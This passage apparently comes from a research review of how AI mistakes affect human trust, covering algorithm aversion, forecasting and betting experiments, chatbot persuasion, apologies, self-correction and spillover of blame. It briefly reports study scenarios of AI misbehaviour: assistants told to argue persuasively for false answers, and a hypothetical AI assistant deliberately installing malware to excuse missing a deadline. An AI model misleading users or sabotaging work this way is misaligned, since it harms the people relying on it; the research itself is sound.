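On this theory, the bank's customer might be happy to ask a chatbot for the limit of the deposit guarantee but want a person's advice on where to put her savings. Results vary a lot around the averages, though. Even for tasks where the theory predicts a preference for AI, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports that 80% of new results should fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some studies would still find a preference for humans.

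Qin and colleagues also found that people were more favourable to physical robots than to intangible algorithms, and more favourable when researchers measured attitudes rather than behaviour. Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people, likewise identifies an AI's capability as a factor in whether people accept it.

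None of these averages measures how a mistake affects trust. Qin and colleagues included the 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues and the study by Prahl and Van Swol, but did not test whether seeing errors changed people's preferences. People could prefer humans without having seen any mistakes, and averaging in many studies without visible mistakes could hide a strong reaction to them.

### Algorithms that learn

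Berger and colleagues (2021) tested whether people forgive an algorithm that learns. They varied whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm, whether participants were already familiar with its errors, and whether it improved. Participants relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know. Once they had seen the advisers err, they relied less on the algorithm, but showing them that it could learn offset this loss.

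Those participants saw evidence of improvement. It is less clear whether people would be as forgiving if they were only told that a system learns. In a Chicago Booth article, Dietvorst suggests that people might think a machine-learning model more likely to make a near-perfect forecast than a fixed model with an identical record, but he says he has not studied this.

His suggestion draws on experiments he ran with Soaham Bharti, described in the same article. They found that people feel the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 more strongly than the difference between errors of 10 and 12. People would therefore accept a greater risk of a very bad forecast for a better chance of a nearly perfect one. When outcomes became harder to predict, the algorithm was less likely to be perfect, and participants switched to their own predictions even if they recognised that the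 algorithm was better on average.

This cannot easily explain the bets on airline passengers, because those participants thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. It may matter more when the outcome is so uncertain that the algorithm seems unable to give a perfect answer. If so, people would be most inclined to reject algorithms on hard problems, even when human forecasters do no better.

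### From forecasts to assistants

Participants in the 2015 studies made one choice and had to keep to it, for ten forecasts in the student task and one in the airline task. People who use a system every day can abandon it after another bad result or return to it after a few good ones. Experiments such as *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, in which people forecast a share price over 40 rounds, come closer to that situation.

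Forecasting errors also differ from many chatbot mistakes. Nobody can know in advance exactly how a student will do, so even a good model will usually be off by some amount. The bank's chatbot, however, could have given the correct limit of the deposit guarantee, because that figure is published. People may find a mistake like this harder to excuse than a near miss in a forecast, or easier to avoid next time, because they can look the answer up. Experiments on statistical forecasts cannot show which reaction is more common, so later researchers have tested conversational AI directly.

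Finally, participants who rejected the model could always use a human forecast instead, without spending more time or money. The bank's customer may have no such choice if she asks her question at midnight or cannot afford a financial adviser. Her alternatives might be to search the bank's website, wait until morning or go without an answer. The graduate students whom Pal and colleagues interviewed kept using AI they distrusted because it was available when teaching assistants were not. People in that position who lose confidence in a system may keep using it but check its answers more often, and asking them to bet on one of two forecasters would not show this.

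## Experiments that follow trust through a series of answers

People who use a system regularly may trust it more or less after each answer. To follow these changes, researchers give participants a series of questions, make the system err at chosen points, and measure trust or reliance throughout. Most of these experiments used simulated or very simple systems. They showed that trust usually falls after errors and can stay low for a long time, but their results conflict on whether early or late errors damage trust more.

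### A betting game with 60 questions

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and a percentage for how confident it was. Participants decided whether each answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on their decision, then found out if they were correct and won or lost the bet. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers, and the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

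The AI was normally right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. A participant who worked this out could accept every answer with a confidence of at least 45% and reject the rest, which would give about 91% correct judgements. The control group, 39 people who saw only normal answers, reached 92% later in the session, so they had learned to use the confidence figure about as well as anyone could.

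Another 30 people saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more normal ones. They bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and 78% of their judgements were correct, compared with 89%. The 78% seems to cover the whole session, including the five wrong answers, which almost anyone would have misjudged. After question 40, this group could again tell right answers from wrong ones, judging 90% correctly, but they still bet less than the control group, 5.3 cents compared with 6.8 cents.

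A low bet in this game means that the participant doubted their own judgement of the AI, and so had less faith in its confidence figure. A participant who thought the AI was wrong could bet against it instead.

Comparing two groups can mislead if one happens to contain more cautious people. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore also compared each person's later bets with their own earlier ones, using a method called interrupted time-series analysis. In simplified form, it fits this equation to the bets:

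bet at question t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂ × (1 if t > 15, otherwise 0)

β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the steady trend as people gain experience, and β₂ is the sudden change once the bad answers are over. The full version also allows for the fact that people's bets tend to resemble their most recent ones. The estimate of β₂ was −1.4, so people bet 1.4 cents less than their earlier bets and the general trend would have predicted. The gap between the two groups was about the same size, at 1.2 cents up to question 40 and 1.5 cents afterwards. A weakness of the estimate is that it relies on only ten normal questions to show how each person bet before the errors.

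Some caution was justified, because by question 15 a typical participant had seen about five right and five wrong answers with confidence above 55%, so high-confidence answers had been right only about half the time. By question 60 the count was about 29 right and 5 wrong, or 85% correct. A correct bet won as much as an incorrect one lost, so by then a participant who only wanted to maximise winnings should have been betting the full 10 cents on such answers, unless they feared another bad run.

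In a third group, 40 people saw five answers that were right but had confidence of only 10% to 40%. This lowered bets less than confidently wrong answers did, but it cost participants almost as much money. They went on to earn 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents after confidently wrong answers and 5.2 cents in the control group. Underconfidence in right answers can therefore also make people worse at using a system.

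### How many bad answers it takes

Dhuliawala and colleagues repeated the game with one to nine confidently wrong answers. All amounts below are in cents. The earnings are from question 19 onwards, after the confidently wrong answers had ended in every group.

| Bad answers | People | Estimated change in bets | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings per question |
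|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 5.3 |
| 1 | 27 | −0.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 88% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 39 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 82% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 30 | −1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | 30 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 86% | 3.7 |
| 9 | 30 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 84% | 2.9 |

One bad answer had no statistically significant effect on bets, but with only 27 people in that group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The drop in bets grew with the number of bad answers, up to five, and then levelled off. Correct judgements did not follow this pattern, and the groups are small enough that chance could explain much of the unevenness.

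If people expect machines to be perfect, the first error should cause most of the loss of trust. That did not happen in this game, but the game is a poor test of the idea. The AI was wrong about three times in the first ten questions even when it was working normally, so participants had no reason to think it was perfect. They had learned only that it was unsure when it was wrong, and the bad answers did not fit that pattern.

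### Doubts about other kinds of question

In a further experiment, the AI answered both trivia and maths questions, with a label showing which was which, but gave confidently wrong answers to only one kind. For 31 people these were the trivia questions, and for another 31 the maths questions. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the kind of question with confidently wrong answers and by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, on the other kind.

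This fits the finding in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated. It can be reasonable, because if a system's confidence figure is unreliable for maths, that is some reason to doubt it for trivia. Participants also distinguished between maths and trivia to some extent, which may be harder with a chatbot, where questions aren't labelled by type.

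### Seeing a score instead of each mistake

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes an experiment that gave people feedback once, halfway through, rather than after every answer as in the betting game. Participants predicted whether real people at 40 speed-dating events had wanted to see their date again. They made each prediction, saw a model's, and could then change their own. After 20 events, they learned what percentage they and the model had each got right, but not which predictions were wrong.

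In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, the model always got 80% of the first 20 events right. Before starting, some participants read that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy. These claims affected how often people switched to the model's prediction after disagreeing with it. They accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switching before people saw its score on those 20 events and 1.4% afterwards. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

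After people saw a score showing that the model was wrong a fifth of the time, their final predictions agreed with the model's more often than before. This happened in every group, even among people who had read that the model was 95% accurate. It was probably because the score also showed people their own results, and only 3.4% of them had done at least as well as the model. However, everyone saw a score, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the increase.

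Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people became less willing to choose a model after seeing its results, even when they also saw that their own results were worse. Two differences between the studies might explain the contrast. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw individual forecasts turn out wrong, while Yin and colleagues' participants saw only a total. The first group also had to choose either the model or the human outright, while people in the speed-dating task could decide case by case.

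In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. The stated accuracy still affected how often people switched to the model's predictions after they saw it score 100%, but had no detectable effect after they saw it score 55%. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the model got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 events right, then made the same predictions for everyone in the second half, 80% of them correct. People who had seen a higher score switched to the model's predictions more often, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. Those who had seen it score 55% therefore made less use of advice that had since improved, but they got no further feedback and could not have known about the improvement.

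*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that when people received feedback after each prediction, their trust in an accurate system generally rose over time. But when someone had followed the AI and its prediction turned out to be further from the truth than their own estimate, they trusted it less on the next task and made larger errors. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

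### Early and late errors

Under the Beta calculation, an early error causes a larger immediate drop in trust than a late one, but the order of the answers doesn't affect the final level. Two people who have each seen 50 right answers and one wrong one should trust the system equally, whenever the wrong one came.

*When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments in which a large error soon after people started using a predictive algorithm reduced their reliance on it substantially and persistently. The same kind of error after long use reduced reliance less, and only temporarily. Timing had no significant effect when people had more control over how to use the predictions. Similarly, people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments judged a model less harshly when they could adjust its forecasts.

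An early error can make a bad first impression only on people who notice it. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals with labels from a simulated classifier, 19 of them right and 21 wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first and others saw all the wrong ones first, and nobody told them which labels were right. Of the 111 people in the analysis, about half had studied entomology for at least a year at university and the rest knew little about it.

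The order affected only the people who knew about insects. Those who saw the right labels first reported more trust on average across their eight ratings. That alone doesn't show a bias towards first impressions, because someone who kept a perfect running score would have put the classifier's accuracy at an average of 80% over those ratings if the right labels came first, and 17% if the wrong ones did. The final estimates of accuracy are better evidence, because everyone had seen the same 40 labels by then. Knowledgeable people who had started with the right labels still thought the classifier significantly more accurate than those who had started with the wrong ones.

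The participants' comments are consistent with these results. Of 28 knowledgeable people who saw the correct labels first, 21 said their trust had fallen as the classifier got worse. Of 27 who saw the wrong labels first, only 8 said their trust had risen as the classifier improved, and 11 said they never trusted it. One noticed the improvement, "but by then I distrusted the system". The novices overestimated the classifier's accuracy whichever labels they saw first, probably because they couldn't recognise most of its mistakes.

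Showing people a system's weaknesses at the start may have a similar effect. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) hoped that a debugging exercise, in which people critically examined an AI's performance, would help them rely on it at the right times. In their experiment with 234 people, the exercise reduced reliance instead, which they thought might be because participants saw the weaknesses so early.

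Some experiments find that late errors damage trust at least as much as early ones. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine that they were screening images for military threats or for social media content harmful to children. An AI classified 14 images. Most participants saw it raise one false alarm, on the first image, the last or a random one, while the others saw no mistakes. Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 3.11 after an error on the first image and 3.01 after an error on the last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, when the last image brought a severe error, compared with 3.35 when it brought a mild one.

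The combination of a mistake's severity and timing mattered mainly in the military scenario. When Freel and colleagues left out the people who had seen no mistakes, the combined effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08), so the exact pattern is uncertain.

The timing of the measurements helps reconcile these results. Freel and colleagues measured trust once, right after the final image, so people who had just seen an error had no time to recover, while those who saw an error on the first image then saw 13 correct classifications. *When Algorithms Err* also found that a late error reduced reliance, but the researchers kept measuring long enough to see reliance recover. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) likewise found that trust fell after both early and late errors when 208 people assessed 14 legal cases with an algorithm's advice. Late errors probably affect trust more over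 the next answer or two, and early errors more over the rest of the series.

### How quickly trust recovers

In Dhuliawala and colleagues' main experiment, bets had barely recovered even 45 questions after the last bad answer. One reason may be that errors affect trust more than successes do. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found this difference when they gave people an automated aid for finding faults in a simulated control task. The Beta calculation also predicts it when trust is high.

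Trust can recover quickly, though, even while the errors continue. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) tested robots that help people with physical tasks. When a bathing robot began making deliberate errors, people rated it less reliable and less technically competent. By the last set of ratings, their trust had almost returned to its starting level, although the robot was still making mistakes. The researchers could not explain the recovery, but suggested that people may have seen these errors as less severe than those of a feeding robot. People may have got used to mistakes that did them no harm, whereas participants in the betting game had lost money.

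### Errors on easy tasks

*Learning From the Slips of Others* describes two findings from earlier research on automation. Errors stand out more when the operator could easily have done the task themselves, and the first failure someone experiences strongly influences how they use the system afterwards, which researchers call the "first failure effect".

In early experiments with an aid that helped people detect targets, errors on easy trials undermined trust in the aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In another, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both kinds, and the researchers also varied whether the errors were misses or false alarms.

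There are two possible explanations for why errors on easy tasks reduce trust more than errors on hard ones. People may take a failure on an easy task as a sign of low ability, as the theory of human learning about AI suggests, or they may notice it more often. In the insect experiment, novices were untroubled by mistakes they could not see, which shows how much noticing can matter. If noticing is the main reason, feedback on every answer should make easy and hard errors more similar in their effect on trust. That might partly explain why Anthis and colleagues found little difference with generative AI.

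### What the simple designs leave out

The systems in these experiments gave very short advice, such as a yes or no, a label, or an answer with a percentage. A chatbot can also explain a wrong answer, argue for it or apologise when someone objects, and any of these might change how people react.

The experimenters also decided when the errors would occur. Five confidently wrong answers in a row are a clear sign that something has changed, but a chatbot's errors may be scattered over months and depend on what people ask. The sessions were also brief. The betting game took under seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that trust or distrust may fade when people use a system only occasionally.

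Immediate feedback is probably the largest difference between these experiments and everyday use. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters, using assistants built on large language models. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an assistant, and could then change their answers. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. The bank's chatbot gives its customer no feedback on whether its answer was correct, so she could keep trusting it through a series of mistakes that would have lost the trust of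 players in the betting game.

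## Experiments with errors made by generative AI

Generative AI produces whole texts and pictures, so it can make more kinds of errors than a system that gives a label or a forecast. Researchers have begun to measure what people do after such errors, for instance by asking them to bid for another use of the tool or by counting how often they follow its next piece of advice. People relied on the AI less when the researchers revealed its errors, while unrevealed errors had almost no effect on reliance.

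### Bidding for a tool that makes mistakes

Anthis and colleagues showed their 577 participants an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams of linked boxes. For each diagram, participants saw a sketch of the intended result and another user's prompt, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw what it produced. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, and these were either the simplest or the most complex. A summary at the end gave the percentage of errors, which made the errors hard to overlook.

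Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with money the researchers had given them. Those who got to use it wrote their own prompt for a new diagram and won $0.50 if the tool drew it correctly. Each bid was the most the participant would pay. The computer picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price, not their bid, and used the tool. Everyone else paid nothing and could not win the $0.50.

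This is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. People do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth, because the bid determines whether they buy but not what they pay. Someone who values the chance at $0.25 but bids $0.35 makes extra purchases only at prices between $0.25 and $0.35, where they lose money on average. If they bid $0.15, they miss worthwhile purchases at prices such as $0.20.

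| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Average bid | Value of one use if the tool keeps failing at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors led to lower bids, but bids fell by only 6 cents while the expected value fell by 20. The expected value is a rough benchmark, because participants may have doubted that their own prompts would work as well as the ones they had watched, and risk-averse people bid less than a gamble is worth. But if these reasons had put bids a fixed percentage below the expected value, bids would have fallen by 12 cents, from $0.27 to $0.15.

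The bids look more like those of people who already had firm opinions about AI. Ten diagrams are not much evidence to someone who has used similar tools for years. Under the Beta calculation, a prior belief equivalent to 9 successes in 23 attempts would produce all three averages. This belief is pessimistic, perhaps because it includes doubts about writing prompts. It is only an illustration, because many beliefs could roughly fit three averages.

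Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, but they did affect how participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Participants rated these before and after the tasks, and the change was less favourable when the errors had been on easy diagrams. In an exploratory comparison, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people who know little about AI judge it more by what they know about humans, which would explain this result.

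### Talking to an assistant that is always wrong

Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues talked to an assistant about five reasoning questions, whereas those in the diagram experiment could not discuss an error with the tool. The five questions came from a set of 30, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. Participants had already answered all 30 and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth of the same size is smoother.

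The assistant in the first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers mainly measured how often participants switched to its answer.

In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one the participant felt very unsure about, and the assistant was right about half the time. In Experiment 3, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint giving the assistant's answer instead of having a conversation.

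| Experiment | People | Told the correct answers? | Switched if the assistant had always been right | Switched if right half the time | Switched if always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, hint | 103 | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, hint | 114 | No | 19% | – | 16% |

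The assistant's record affected reliance only when people learned the correct answer after each conversation. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their results might have differed because different kinds of people took part. Experiment 3 rules out that explanation because the researchers randomly chose who received feedback.

Feedback helped people distinguish a reliable assistant from an unreliable one, but it did not protect them from a reliable assistant's first mistake. In Experiment 3, 67% of people who received feedback gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of after an assistant with a perfect record argued against it, compared with 38% of those who received none. A good record can therefore increase overreliance on the next wrong answer.

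Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained. The difference between 67% and 38% suggests that confirmed successes can also raise trust. Their planned test for such a rise, in a fourth experiment, found no significant change. An exploratory comparison in the same experiment, which better accounted for how often the AI argued for the right answer, did find a significant rise, from 74% to 90%.

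In Experiment 1, 61% of people switched to an assistant's answer just after it had been wrong four times in a row. This could have been reasonable, because they were close to guessing on the fifth question and would do better by following the assistant if it was still right more than half the time, as they may have believed. Someone whose initial belief was equivalent to having seen 9 right answers and 1 wrong one would still expect it to be right 64% of the time after four errors. If that belief was equivalent to only 3 right and 1 wrong, they would expect 38% and should have chosen the opposite answer.

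Across Experiment 3, 42% of people switched after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. A good record increased switching in both cases, with no significant difference in the size of the increase. The ability to argue seems to have made the assistant more persuasive whatever its record, without making people ignore that record.

### Errors that nobody reveals

Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant in Experiment 3 persuaded slightly more people than the always-right one, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the assistant's accuracy, but was very unlikely to miss one as large as the 46-point gap that appeared with feedback.

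People without feedback did resist many of the false claims. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations of Experiment 3, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But resisting false claims did not make them more wary in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

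The design also prevented participants from judging the assistant by how often it agreed with them, as people who know a subject often can. Every participant had been right about two of the first four questions and wrong about the other two, so an always-right assistant and an always-wrong one each agreed with them twice. In everyday use, a knowledgeable person might become suspicious of a usually wrong chatbot without any feedback, because it would contradict them more often than a good one would.

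This clue would do little to help people who ask about things they don't know. When Jones and colleagues combined all four experiments, they estimated that the AI was about as persuasive when wrong as when right among people who were 50% confident in their own answer. Among people who were 90% confident, it was 17 percentage points more persuasive when right. But confidence is an imperfect guide, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

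People who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, even though they got more of the initial questions right. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. In the experiment with insect photographs, by contrast, only people with relevant training lost trust after early errors. A trained person can recognise a mislabelled insect at a glance but may have to work to refute a false argument about probability.

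Participants sometimes reported doubts that did not affect their behaviour. In Experiment 2, those without feedback rated the always-right assistant as incorrect less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 versus 4.0 out of 7), but they followed both about equally. In Experiment 1, people said they would be unlikely to follow the always-wrong assistant's advice in a real situation, although most had just followed it in the experiment. A survey of the same people would have overstated how much the errors reduced reliance.

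Jones and colleagues tested undergraduates in the first three experiments and paid nobody for correct answers, so people with more at stake might have been more careful. The assistants were also following instructions to argue for false answers as persuasively as possible. A chatbot that makes a mistake without such instructions may withdraw it when someone objects. Even these assistants sometimes conceded, and they then persuaded only 8% of the people who had disagreed with them, compared with 71% when they did not concede.

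Feedback outside the laboratory is rarely as clear as in these experiments. Someone who follows a chatbot's career advice and doesn't get the job cannot easily tell whether the advice was bad. Some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer.

### AI and human advisers

In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 people online. Of these, 263 received advice, either from an AI (now GPT-5) or from one of the other 123 participants, and learned the correct answer after each conversation. Across all the conversations, they ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. Even in the first conversation, before the advisers had a track record, the AI changed the minds of 83% of those who disagreed with it, and human advisers changed the minds of 50%.

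Errors nevertheless reduced the AI's influence more than that of human advisers. When advisers had been right in all of the first four conversations, 90% of people switched to the AI's answer in the fifth, and 51% switched to a human adviser's. When advisers had been wrong in two of the four, the figures were 55% and 45%. The drop was 35 percentage points for the AI but only 6 for humans, which is small enough to be due to chance.

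This only partly fits algorithm aversion, because people followed an AI that had made two errors at least as often as a human who had made two. The result also conflicts with Herold and colleagues' finding that participants gave more weight to a human forecaster's record than to an AI's.

The human advisers' record may have mattered so little because their arguments were weak. Someone who had been right four times but explained the answers badly may not have seemed like an expert. The advisers' median message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the AI. Even when the researchers told them to argue for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One apparently invented claim was that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

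The experiment therefore compares a fluent AI with ordinary people who had to defend answers they often did not believe. It does not show how people would choose between the bank's chatbot and a trained clerk. It also does not show the effect of calling an adviser an AI, because the researchers never told participants whether their adviser was an AI or a human. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI recognised it as one, but those who talked to a human guessed no better than chance.

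### Apologies and explanations

Chatbots often apologise when users point out a mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people which kinds of apology they preferred. They read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice, then chose between two replies to her complaint. A rote apology just said sorry, an explanatory one gave the cause of the error, and an empathic one acknowledged the trouble the error might have caused.

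| Chatbot's error | Preferred apology |
|---|---|
| Gave the wrong time for a booking because of a time-zone mix-up | Explanatory |
| Suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving and teamwork | Empathic |
| Cited a research article that does not exist | No significant preference |

Overall, people preferred apologies that explained the error, and about half of those who chose one said they valued knowing what had gone wrong. But some saw the explanation as an excuse, particularly when the chatbot attributed a sexist assumption to its training data. Some who preferred the rote apology liked that it was short, and some who rejected the empathic apology found it insincere.

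Of these errors, the invented article is most like the bank chatbot's false credit to the Evening Gazette. Participants said they would be less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the invented article than after the wrong booking time. About 15% of their comments on the invented article mentioned using the chatbot differently, such as by checking its references.

These preferences do not show that any apology restored trust, because a person might like one apology better than another and still stop using the chatbot. Participants did not rate their trust after each apology or decide whether to use the chatbot again, and the study made no comparison with a chatbot that did not apologise. Every apology also came with a correct answer, and Alice was always satisfied with it.

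Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, compared ways for a conversational agent to respond after it misunderstood a user or failed to understand them. Trust was higher when the agent apologised, explained its error or offered alternative options than when it attempted no repair. Asking the user for help did not significantly raise trust.

The same researchers also measured behaviour in an experiment with 261 people, published in *Information Systems Frontiers*. According to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, apologies and follow-up questions restored stated trust about as well as explanations and alternative options did, but significantly more people continued to use the system after receiving explanations. People may return to a system that keeps making mistakes, so continued use does not show that they are making good decisions.

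An apology is a good reason to trust a chatbot again only if it makes future mistakes less likely. *From Apology to Action* (2026) tested a similar question with AI models playing a game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. After betraying a cooperative partner, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated in about 73% of the next rounds if it had apologised and 41% if it had not. After both players had betrayed each other, Mistral Large 3 cooperated in 49% of the next rounds if it had apologised and 94% if it had not. Betrayal in a game is different from a factual error, but the results suggest that an apology may be a better sign of future behaviour from some models than from others.

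### Who corrects the mistake

Feedback can also come from the chatbot that made the error. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After small talk, Drew made a false claim about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Either Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry later corrected the claim.

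All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by similar amounts, but they affected Drew's reputation differently. People rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it had corrected itself and at 4.8 when either of the others had corrected it. Ratings of its expertise showed a similar gap. Some people saw self-correction as a sign of honesty or as evidence that Drew could learn. Evidence of learning had also helped the algorithm in the study by Berger and colleagues.

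Sen and Lee's experiment supports the conclusion that self-correction damaged the chatbot's credibility less than correction by someone else did. They go further and conclude that self-correction fixed the error without damaging credibility. But every group saw the chatbot, Drew, make a mistake, and people rated its trustworthiness only at the end, so we can't tell how much they would have trusted it without the mistake. They also never had to decide whether to follow Drew's advice again.

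When the correction came from outside, Drew's earlier friendliness could count against it. One participant felt that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". The bank's customer might likewise react differently to learning the real limit from a newspaper than from the chatbot's own correction the next day, even though the information would be the same.

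## Experiments on blame for the host and for other AI systems

If the bank's chatbot gives a wrong figure for the deposit guarantee, the customer might also lose trust in other banks' chatbots, or in the bank itself. Researchers have tested both kinds of spillover, mostly by asking people for their opinions after they read about a failure. After one AI system failed, people expected other AI systems to fail too, and they usually generalised less from one person's failure to other people. They judged a company less harshly when a simple algorithm had made the mistake than when an employee had. This difference disappeared when the algorithm had a human name, learned from data or interacted with customers, as many chatbots do.

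### Other AI systems

Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies with 3,724 people. Participants read that an algorithm or a person working for one public body had made mistakes. They then rated how likely another algorithm or person, working elsewhere, was to make mistakes too, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Some scenarios came from real news stories about algorithms, but for half the participants "a person" replaced "an algorithm". In one scenario, Arkansas cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32.

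| Failure | People | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security payments | 300, representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| False accusations of benefit fraud | 202 with a technology background | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
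| Consumer complaints | 200 online workers | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

Perceived similarity seems to explain much of the difference, as Longoni and colleagues had predicted. In the study on unemployment benefits, participants rated algorithms doing this work as more similar to one another (5.60 out of 7) than people doing it (4.46). This gap in perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67 points between the two predictions. Participants who did well on a 16-question test about AI generalised just as much as those who did badly.

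Every group read about a failure, so the ratings alone can't show how much the failure changed anyone's mind. People might have expected more mistakes from algorithms anyway, but a further study with 403 people makes this less likely. Some participants in that study also read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which therefore had very little in common. This lowered the rating for another algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for another person. If people had simply thought algorithms were worse at the job, this information should not have narrowed the gap so much.

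Participants who had read about an algorithm's failure were also less willing to apply for help from an agency that used an algorithm. On a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely), the averages for disability benefits were 3.15 if the state used an algorithm and 2.63 if it used a person. For benefits for families with children, they were 3.97 and 2.93. But expecting further mistakes accounted for only a quarter to a third of these gaps. The rest may reflect reluctance to let an algorithm decide one's case, which people could have felt without hearing of any failure.

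In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) studied deliberate harm, which concerns whether an AI will act well more than whether it will be right. Participants read about a human or AI assistant at a company with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it followed normal procedure. Participants then rated how likely assistants of the same kind were to behave badly, for example by breaking the law. In a second experiment, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general.

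| Group rated | People in experiment | After normal behaviour | After deliberate harm | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 720 | 2.74 | 3.93 | 0.9 |
| Human assistants | 720 | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.7 |
| AIs in general | 684 | 2.51 | 3.61 | 0.8 |
| Humans in general | 684 | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.1 |

(The last column is a calculation from the published averages and standard errors.)

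In the first experiment, one assistant's act lowered opinions of chatbots and human assistants by amounts that did not differ significantly. In the second, it affected opinions of AIs but not of humans. People who had read about the harmful AI still thought AIs less likely to behave badly than humans. The double standard is in how far a single act moved their opinion, and it may be partly reasonable. Under the Beta calculation, one more observation has little effect on people's opinion of a group they already know well, and people have met far more humans than AI systems.

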